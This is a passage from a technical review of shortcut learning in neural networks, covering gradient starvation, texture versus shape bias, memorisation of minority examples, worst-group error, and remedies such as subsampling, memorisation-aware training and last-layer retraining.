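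The bias increased with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Linear networks were relatively unbiased. This is consistent with the worked example, where the shortcut led at first but further training eventually corrected the linear model.

Hermann and colleagues explained the effect of nonlinearity with the *neural tangent kernel*, a measure of how much training on one input changes a very wide network's output on another. Knowing the kernel allows a mathematician to work out what the network will learn without simulating its training. For a linear network with two layers, they proved that sensitivity to the two features does not depend on which is more available. For a ReLU network, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

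(α_s · μ_s)² − (α_c · μ_c)²

Predictivity and availability combine as a product, so the more available of two equally predictive features always has the advantage. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the network favours the less predictive feature if it is amplified more than roughly 1.24 times as much as the other. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It also rests on several approximations, and because it covers only two-layer networks, it does not explain why depth makes the bias worse.

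In pictures, a cue can be more available because it covers a larger area. Hermann and colleagues made pictures of a circle and a square, with each shape's colour predicting the label. A standard image network relied on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. In the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all made a network more accurate on birds in the wrong setting. The background is a strong shortcut partly because it fills so much of the picture.

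### A proof for one nonlinear network

The kernel argument treats a network as nearly linear in its parameters, which leaves out most of what happens when a network develops its own features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network without that simplification. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two:

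y = −x₁ · x₂

The label is +1 when the first two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, differ and −1 when they match. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a minority of examples, whose share is λ. The remaining numbers are noise. A network can use x₃ with a linear rule, but computing the XOR of x₁ and x₂ requires a nonlinear one.

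Training passes through three phases. Each unit in the network has a set of input weights and one output weight.

1. In a very short first phase, the weight that each unit gives to x₃ takes on the same sign as its output weight. From then on, the two reinforce each other.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a constant factor per step, but the fixed amount added to them at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions on typical inputs simply copy x₃.
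3. In the last and longest phase, the majority examples have large positive margins and the minority examples equally large negative ones. The majority examples now produce little gradient, so the shortcut grows more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops. This is gradient starvation in a nonlinear network.

At the end of the period the theorem covers, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for some large constant C. As d grows, majority accuracy approaches 1 and minority accuracy approaches 0. Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that the network would learn XOR in about the same number of steps if the shortcut were absent.

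The result requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a wide enough network, and batches of many more than d examples. Each batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions. The most restrictive condition is that the minority share λ must shrink to zero faster than 1/log(d). Real datasets have a fixed minority share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, and developers may train for longer than the theorem allows.

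The minority share matters because of what happens in the last phase. There, each step changes a unit's shortcut weight w by approximately

η · w · (1 − λ − ψ(γ))

where η is the learning rate, γ is the average size of the margins and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ)). Growth stops when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), at which point the few minority examples pull as hard as the many majority ones. For λ = 0.1 this is log 9, or about 2.2. The shortcut in the worked example would stop at the same margin if the core weight stayed at zero. When λ shrinks fast enough, the network does not reach the balance point within the period covered, and the shortcut keeps growing.

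When the minority share λ is constant, the shortcut eventually stops growing and may shrink, so the XOR weights may be able to catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network then learns XOR. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority share, some units began to learn it after around 500 steps, while others continued to respond to the shortcut. In an idealised network with a single unit, they found that the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 for a minority share of 10% and 0.09 for a share of 1%. Reducing the minority share tenfold therefore makes the XOR weight take more than four times as long to catch up. There is still no proof for the full network.

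Earlier experiments support the idea that shortcuts delay learning of the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports experiments on small networks trained on *parity* functions, which extend XOR to more than two inputs, with an unlimited supply of new examples. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The correlation had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. Yet the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a correlation strength of 0.99. With limited data, slower learning was associated with worse final performance, so a delay that networks would overcome with unlimited data can become a lasting failure.

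### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

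Texture is highly predictive in ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of the pictures. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed shape 81% of the time. The same design could therefore learn to use shape once the easier cue was no longer useful.

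In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed the original finding. They pointed out that the borrowed textures often contained pieces of shape and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds, reporting that removing the background texture substantially raised the shape scores of 86 networks.

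Burgert and colleagues also argued that a conflict between two cues shows which one a network follows, not how much it needs each of them in ordinary pictures. They measured that need by removing one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut the pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail while keeping the edges. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

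| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

This evidence suggests that the older type of CNN depends mainly on local shape, but shuffling 36 pieces may destroy more of the picture than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They used image measurements that did not come from a neural network to estimate how much each alteration reduced the differences between categories, then compared alterations that reduced them equally. In this comparison, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from reduced texture than from distorted shape.

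This does not fully restore the original conclusion, because Jiang and colleagues also altered the images differently. They bent the images, whereas Burgert and colleagues had shuffled them, and they used an ordinary blur, which weakens edges as well as texture. Some of the accuracy lost to blurring may therefore be due to lost shape.

Many of the textures in the original pictures are also hard to recognise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which people identified the shapes and textures. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper also criticises the usual score, which is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

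The experiments agree more on the scale of the cues than on whether those cues are texture. The network limited to tiny patches performed well, and ResNet-50's performance collapsed after fine shuffling. Both results indicate that older CNNs could get much of the information they needed from small regions. Whether to call that information texture or local shape depends partly on how a researcher defines and removes each.

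The experiments also show that the same network design can prefer different cues depending on its training. Repainting the training pictures changed the preferred cue, and modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues also trained the same design from scratch on medical and satellite images. Compared with networks for everyday photographs, the medical networks relied more on colour and the satellite networks more on texture, which often distinguishes a field from a residential area.

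## How memorising the exceptions keeps the shortcut in place

In the logistic regression example, the core input overtook the shortcut after about a hundred steps, because the model could only get the minority examples right by giving the core input more weight. A deep network can instead memorise those examples. Its training error then falls to zero and the gradients become very small, so training no longer pushes the network to learn the core feature, and it can keep using the shortcut on many other examples.

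### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave networks a task they could solve only by memorising. They randomly relabelled the 50,000 small training pictures in CIFAR10, which fall into ten categories. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but it was right on only 9.78% of test pictures, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and was right on 85.75% of test pictures. Perfect training accuracy therefore cannot show whether a network has found a pattern. On ImageNet, another network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels in 1,000 categories. Random labels made training at most a few times longer.

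The researchers also randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted every training example, and their test accuracy declined steadily as the share of random labels rose. A network can learn the pattern in most of the data and memorise the examples that do not fit it. If that pattern is a shortcut, the memorised examples are those in the minority groups.

### Larger models and worst-group error

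In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether shortcuts do more harm in networks with more capacity to memorise. They trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where gender is the shortcut. Because the dataset has few blond men, they divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all four combinations of hair colour and gender had equal weight.

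The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training examples and 25.6% of its test examples. As the networks grew, their training error fell to zero and their average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. A simpler classifier showed the same trend on Waterbirds. Its worst-group test error was 26.6% at the best size, but never below 42.4% once the model was large enough to fit all the training examples.

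Without the extra weight on minority groups, models of every size did badly on those groups. Worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Greater size thus removed the benefit of upweighting, while ordinary training had already failed on these groups even in small models.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, examined ordinary training in more detail, using several image and text architectures. Larger models were never clearly worse on the worst group. Among networks already trained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer network reduced worst-group error by about 18%. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones did no better. Earlier training may have made the larger networks better at recognising birds,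 leaving them fewer examples to memorise.

### Counting the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explained the effect of size by proposing that large models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorisation. They tested this on artificial data with 3,000 training examples, 2,700 from the majority groups and 300 from the minority groups. Each input contained 100 noisy copies of the label, which together formed the core feature, and 100 much less noisy copies of the shortcut attribute.

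Suppose a model averages the 100 core values and predicts the sign of the result. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the signal, so the sign is wrong in about 16% of examples. The noise in the average of the shortcut values has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so that average almost always gives the correct attribute. The model must memorise every training example that its rule gets wrong.

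| Feature the model uses | Majority examples to memorise | Minority examples to memorise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | about 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Core | about 428 | about 48 | about 476 |

The shortcut requires less memorisation than the core feature, even though it is wrong about every minority example. By this count, the core feature would require less if the minority groups made up more than about 16% of the data.

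The experimental results matched the direction of the count. With a 10% minority, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the data, while very large models had errors of around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, the largest models did best. They also did best when the researchers replaced the shortcut values with noise, so the shortcut caused the large models' higher error.

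Sagawa and colleagues then proved a result for a linear model with one core input, one shortcut input and a large number of pure noise inputs. Many different weights classify all the training examples correctly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually settles on the direction with the smallest sum of squared weights, among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. To memorise an example, the model puts weight on the particular noise values in that example. With enough noise inputs, the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so this corrects one prediction and leaves the rest alone. But every memorised example adds to the sum of squares:

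using the shortcut: sum of squares ≤ a + b · n_min / σ²
using the core feature: sum of squares ≥ c · n / σ²

Here n is the number of training examples, n_min the number in the minority groups, σ² the strength of the noise inputs, and a, b and c are constants. If n_min is small enough compared with n, the model relies on the shortcut. Under the theorem's conditions, the large model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group, while a weighted model with no noise inputs misclassifies less than a quarter.

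The proof requires that at most one example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group, a far smaller share than the 5% in Waterbirds. It also assumes that the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true, and that a network might prefer a shortcut because it is simpler.

### Upweighting and subsampling

The same analysis explains why upweighting stops working in large models. A small model cannot fit every training example, so the example weights determine which errors it makes. Once a model is large enough to fit them all, it has no training errors to trade off, and in the linear case it converges to the same direction whatever the example weights.

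In *subsampling*, the developer instead changes the data, discarding examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. In the artificial dataset, this would leave 300 majority and 300 minority examples. A model that used the shortcut would still have to memorise 300 of them, but one that used the core feature would have to memorise only about 95.

On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. Among networks trained on the full dataset with upweighting, the smallest did best, with a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. With subsampling, larger networks had lower average and worst-group errors. Upweighting also worked better in large models when a strong penalty on large weights stopped them from fitting every training example. Both upweighting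 and subsampling require group labels, as does most group-based training.

### Noise specific to each example

The argument so far depends on examples having details that a network can use to memorise them. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the effect of those details in a model with three kinds of input:

x = (core feature, γ · shortcut feature, noise)

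The core feature depends on the label y. The shortcut feature depends on an attribute a, which equals y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.5 in testing. The factor γ, set to 5, makes the shortcut easier to learn. The noise is a list of random numbers that is different in every example and unrelated to y or a.

The model began by following the shortcut in both cases. Without the noise, it then shifted to the core feature, as in the earlier logistic regression. With the noise, it memorised the minority examples and never shifted. Training accuracy was perfect either way.

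Adding noise to the earlier example shows how much is needed. Suppose there are 100 training examples, ten of them exceptions, and each of the 100 has one extra input that is zero in all the others. The weights with the smallest sum of squares can be calculated exactly. A new example has its own extra input, for which the model has learned no weight, so only the core and shortcut weights affect its margin.

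| Size of extra input | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Margin on a new majority example | Margin on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.83 | −0.28 |

All three models classify all 100 training examples correctly, but the last misclassifies every new exception. These errors begin when the extra input reaches a size of about 6.9. Below that, the model memorises a little but still classifies new exceptions correctly.

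Bayat and colleagues proved a general version for linear models with very many training examples. If there is no example-specific noise, the trained model is right on almost every new example. If there is noise, and the shortcut is large enough relative to it, the model's answer on almost every new example is the value of a, so the model does no better than guessing on test data in which a and y are unrelated. The theorem also requires enough noise inputs for the noise in different examples to be nearly unrelated.

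In both analyses, the memorised noise has no effect on new inputs. In real data, a memorised detail may turn up again, so overfitting can create new shortcuts as well as preserve old ones. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one category, such as the digit zero. They then added it to test images and counted how often this raised the network's predicted probability for that category by more than a set amount. For one pattern of random pixels, this happened much more often once the pattern was in just one to three of at least 50,000 training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a held-out test would not have revealed this.

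### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues used this account to design *memorisation-aware training* (MAT). A network's predictions on its training examples are of little use for finding the exceptions, because it may have memorised them. Its predictions on unseen examples are more useful, because a network that relies on a shortcut will usually get unseen exceptions wrong. The method has four steps.

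1. Split the training data into random halves and train a network on each, using a procedure that encourages it to rely on the shortcut. Each network then predicts the labels of the half it did not see.
2. Calibrate these predictions by checking how often each predicted label goes with each true label. This gives every training example x a probability p̄(y | x) for each possible label y.
3. Train a new network f, adding the logarithms of these probabilities to its scores before calculating the loss:

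   loss = ℓ(softmax(f(x) + log p̄(· | x)), y)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The developer stops training when worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set no longer improves. If nobody has labelled the groups in that set, the developer can guess them from the mistakes of the networks from the first step. After training, the developer uses f without the added term.

The effect is easy to see in the logistic regression example. Suppose the networks from the first step rely on the shortcut, so that p̄ gives the label it indicates a probability of 0.9. Before f has learned anything, the model's probability of error is then 0.1 on majority examples and 0.9 on minority examples, instead of 0.5 on both. The gradients become

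on w_c: 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18
on w_s: 5 · (0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9) = 0

In ordinary training, the corresponding gradients at the first step were 0.5 and 2.0. The added term already accounts for everything the shortcut can explain, so the loss would not fall further if f learned the shortcut too.

The table compares MAT with ordinary training when neither had group labels, even for choosing the final model. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments in a collection of online comments.

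| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | MAT: average | MAT: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.5% | 66.4% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.4% | 54.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.1% | 67.9% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 81.3% | 67.2% | 85.7% | 68.1% |

The gains were large on the two image datasets and smaller on text. An earlier method used the same kind of mistakes on held-out data to guess the groups, then applied group-based training. It came within about one percentage point of MAT on the first three datasets and was four points better on CivilComments. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the held-out predictions, however a developer uses them.

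Bayat and colleagues also measured memorisation by estimating how much each Waterbirds training image affected the network's prediction for that same image. After ordinary training, this effect was larger for minority images than for majority ones. After MAT, it was smaller overall and similar across groups.

### Where networks store the exceptions

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a network that memorise minority examples. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and ranked its channels (each the output of one filter) by the size of their weights and, separately, by how strongly the loss on a given group depended on those weights. They then set the weights of the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured the change in training accuracy.

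Removing two channels caused the largest change in a minority group, 11.96 percentage points, equivalent to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The largest change in a majority group was 2.15 points. Replacing the weights with random values had similar effects. Adding random noise to the weights had smaller effects, but still changed the minority groups more than the majority groups. Accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable when the channels changed, which suggests that the channels held information about particular training images rather than a general ability to recognise such birds. The channels were spread across several layers.

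However, this network had memorised only some of the exceptions. Its training accuracy was 48% for landbirds on water and 70% for waterbirds on land, only 12 to 13 points above its test accuracy on the same groups. The network's predictions may also have had lower confidence on minority images, in which case almost any disturbance would change more predictions on those images than on others.

You et al. then tried to stop the network from relying on so few channels. At the start of each round of further training, they made a copy of the network with the top 0.01% of channels removed. They then trained the full network to produce internal features similar to the copy's while still predicting the labels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 points on Waterbirds and 10.77 on CelebA. For a vision transformer, the gains were 23.83 and 9.45 points. The extra training also changed the loss function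 and compared altered versions of each picture, so the gains are not a clean test of whether memorisation in those channels had caused the errors.

A simpler check needs no access to the network's internals. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred the Waterbirds training images after training and recorded which predictions changed. About 70% changed in each minority group, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the majority groups. Kumar explains this by proposing that the network fits minority images one by one, which makes its predictions for them more fragile than predictions based on a rule that many images share. But blurring removes the fine details of the bird and leaves the colours of the background, so a network that had partly learned to recognise birds might react the same way. The experiment covered one dataset and one training run.

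### When memorising rare cases helps

Memorisation is not always a failure. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a training procedure memorises the label of example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on example i | trained with it) − P(correct on example i | trained without it)

The score is near 1 if the network gets the example right only after training on it, and near 0 if the other examples are enough to predict its label.

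Feldman observes that many datasets have a *long tail* of rare subtypes that together make up a substantial share of the data. Some subtypes appear only once among n training examples. If such a subtype has a frequency of around 1/n, more examples of it will probably appear when the model is used, and memorising the one training example can help with them. If the subtype is much rarer, memorising the example is useless. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise the example in both cases.

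Feldman calculated how much a model's error increases if it doesn't memorise rare examples. The calculation assumes 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subtypes, where the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. A model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

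Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this benefit in real networks. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared those trained on a given image with those that were not. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. They also found 1,298 test images for which a single memorised training image made a substantial difference. In most of the pairs they inspected, the two images looked alike.

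The theory applies when rare subtypes appear again when the model is used, their labels are mostly correct, and learning one member of a subtype improves predictions for the others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

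Feldman's argument for memorising applies to labels that cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. Waterbirds on land are rare, but they do not fit this argument well. The Waterbirds dataset contains more than a thousand pictures of waterbirds on water, and a network that had learned what those birds look like would not need to memorise the 56 on land. Memorisation is more useful for a species that appears in only one picture.

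Common measures of difficulty do not separate pictures with an unusual object from pictures with an unusual background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports that one such score, based on the network's errors during training, changed significantly when the researchers removed the background from Waterbirds pictures. An ordinary bird in an unusual place could therefore seem harder to learn than an unusual bird in an ordinary place, and a developer who used the score to choose what a network should memorise could easily confuse the two.

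### When overfitting is harmless

A model can also memorise errors in the training data and still predict well on new data, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. Bayat and colleagues showed this by training models to predict a number that followed a smooth curve, with small random errors added to the training values. When the inputs contained a little example-specific noise, the model learned the curve and used the noise to reproduce the errors. Its predictions had a sharp spike at each training point but followed the curve everywhere else. With ten times as much noise, the model relied on the noise before it had fully learned the curve, and its predictions were worse. Without input noise, it could reproduce the errors only by bending the curve, and it failed badly on new points.

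No one has yet fully explained why overfitting is so often harmless in deep networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) compares the older and newer theories. In the older theory, training error is provably a good guide to error on new data when training can produce only a limited enough set of models, but large networks are too flexible for this guarantee to be useful. Newer accounts propose that training selects a simple model from all those that fit the data, for example one with small weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with accuracy on new data. The analysis by Sagawa and colleagues gives another reason for caution, because in it the preference for small weights leads the model to the shortcut.

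Researchers in this debate also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers trained on data from two sources, such as two hospitals, where the shortcut's link with the label differs. They proved that in some settings with many more inputs than examples, any method that fits all the training data with a positive margin will, with high probability, produce a classifier that relies heavily on the shortcut. For some strength and direction of the shortcut's link with the label, that classifier does no better than guessing. A method that does not fit every example can succeed on the same data. In these settings, there is a classifier that fits every example using only the core feature, but the data do not contain enough information to pick it out from the others.

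The theorem covers linear classifiers in settings chosen for the proof, so it does not show that every network with zero training error will fail. The large networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on subsampled CelebA could fit all of the roughly 5,500 remaining examples, yet they had the lowest worst-group error in that comparison.

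## What a network does when its cue fails

The exceptions a network memorises in training rarely help it classify new ones, so when a shortcut fails on a new input, the network's answer depends on what else it has learned and how the cue failed. The cue may point to the wrong answer, as when a network relies on the background and a waterbird stands in a forest. The cue may be absent, as when someone pastes the bird onto plain grey. Or the whole input may be unlike the training data, as when someone gives a chest X-ray to a network trained on birds.

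### Wrong cues and missing cues

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the scores of a network trained on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its score for the bird alone and its score for the background alone. As an invented example, suppose the network predicts "waterbird" when the total score s is positive, and gives that label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

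| Picture | Bird | Background | Total | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +2 | +3 | +5 | waterbird, 99% |
| Waterbird on grey | +2 | 0 | +2 | waterbird, 88% |
| Waterbird on land | +2 | −3 | −1 | landbird, 73% |
| Unfamiliar picture, no signal from either part | 0 | 0 | 0 | either, 50% |

The network in this example has learned something about birds. That is enough when the background is missing, but a misleading background outweighs it.

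Kirichenko and colleagues measured the same pattern in real networks. They trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on images with ordinary backgrounds and with plain grey ones.

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
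| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained with no exceptions to the match between background and label. It did worse than guessing on its worst group, yet recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network in the last row, which was trained only on grey pictures. The last-row network cannot have linked backgrounds to labels, but it did about as badly on ordinary backgrounds as the network trained with a 95% match. Worst-group accuracy should therefore be read with some caution, because scenery that a network has never learned to ignore can lower its accuracy as much as a shortcut does.

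A model can be almost as confident when its cue is wrong as when it is right. After two training steps in the logistic regression example, the model gave its answer a probability of 81% when the cue was right and 79% when it was wrong. The XOR network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed behaves the same way when exceptions are rare enough. In their simulations with more exceptions, the minority margins eventually became positive.

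Removing a cue can also mislead a network. A network that relies on chest tubes will treat the lack of a tube as evidence of a healthy lung, so a missing cue has the same effect as a wrong one.

### The argument that networks lack a fallback

A common explanation for these failures is that the network had nothing to fall back on. The argument has four premises:

1. The network relies on a shortcut feature.
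2. In use, it receives inputs on which that feature is missing or misleading.
3. On those inputs, it has no second valid feature to answer from.
4. It cannot decline to answer.

If all four hold, the network can do no better than guess when the feature is missing, and will do worse when the feature is misleading.

Waterbirds, CelebA and the hospital X-rays are good evidence that networks rely on shortcuts. How often the shortcut fails depends on where people use the network, and average accuracy falls sharply only when exceptions to the shortcut become more common than they were in training.

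The results on grey backgrounds suggest that a second feature is often present but cannot outweigh a misleading cue. They contradict the stronger claim that there is no second feature.

An ordinary classifier can only output labels, so it cannot decline to answer. A developer can add that option, but it helps only if the network's confidence is lower on the inputs it would get wrong. Even then, declining only prevents a wrong answer and leaves somebody else to decide the case, whereas falling back on a second feature lets the network answer correctly.

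### Retraining the last layer

If the core feature is already inside the network, a developer may be able to bring it into use without retraining everything. The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum,

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

where z₁ … z_d are the features that the earlier layers extract from the input. If some features respond to the bird and others to the background, changing the weights is enough to change which of them the network relies on. Kirichenko and colleagues did this in four steps, a method they called deep feature reweighting.

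1. Train the whole network on all the training data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Assemble a small set of held-out examples with groups of equal size, by keeping all of the smallest group and a random selection from each of the others.
4. Pass these examples through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to the features by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.

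They repeated the last two steps with ten random selections and averaged the weights. In the balanced examples, the background no longer predicts the label, so giving it weight does not lower the loss. If the new layer in the invented example ignored the background completely, the prediction for the waterbird on land would change from "landbird" with 73% confidence to "waterbird" with 88%.

| Dataset | Original: average | Original: worst group | Retrained: average | Retrained: worst group |
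|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 65.9% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% | 87.2% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell on all four datasets. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer, so giving up the shortcut lowers them.

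The Waterbirds networks may have learned their bird features from ImageNet. To test networks without that pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which served as the shortcut, and something harder to classify in the bottom half: other digits, clothing, or cars and trucks. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the network relied on it entirely and scored 0% on the worst group. But a logistic regression fitted to the network's features could still classify the bottom half accurately when it showed digits or clothing, though not when it showed cars or trucks. When the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training pictures, the regression could classify all three kinds of bottom half accurately.

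Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored the harder half of such pictures. Their result was about the networks' answers, so it doesn't rule out that the features still contain information about the harder half.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method works. In earlier experiments it had helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself might remove the bias. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out sets, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave substantial gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that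 of a network trained entirely on data with the same ratio.

The balanced examples therefore show which feature to rely on. Someone has to collect them before the network is deployed, which usually requires knowing what the cue is. Once deployed, the network cannot reweight its own features when a background is misleading, so it can fall back on an unused core feature only if a developer reweights the features.

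Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, offer an explanation for why the last layer neglects a core feature that is available to it. Training tends to favour small weights, and a feature with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect. In terms of how heavily the classifier uses each independent direction in the features, the cost of its weights is

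v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

where v_k is the use it makes of direction k and λ_k is the variance of the features along it. A direction with 25 times the variance costs only a twenty-fifth as much to use. *Whitening* rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance, which removes the discount.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on the kind of artificial data that Bayat and colleagues used, with a shortcut five times as large as the core feature. Their theorem, which assumes more noise inputs than examples, implies that after whitening the weight is about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the shortcut. Even at five times the core feature's size, the shortcut then contributes only about 0.02 to a typical score. Whitening needs no group labels and also improved robustness on standard benchmarks, but it can only redistribute weight among features the network has already learned.

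### When the core feature is missing or mixed with the cue

Retraining only the last layer has clear limits, even on ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on the repainted pictures from the texture experiments. The share of answers that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% when the entire network is trained on those pictures. Much of what the network needs to recognise shape apparently has to develop in the earlier layers.

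In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can discard core features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting a classifier to selected features from all the layers.

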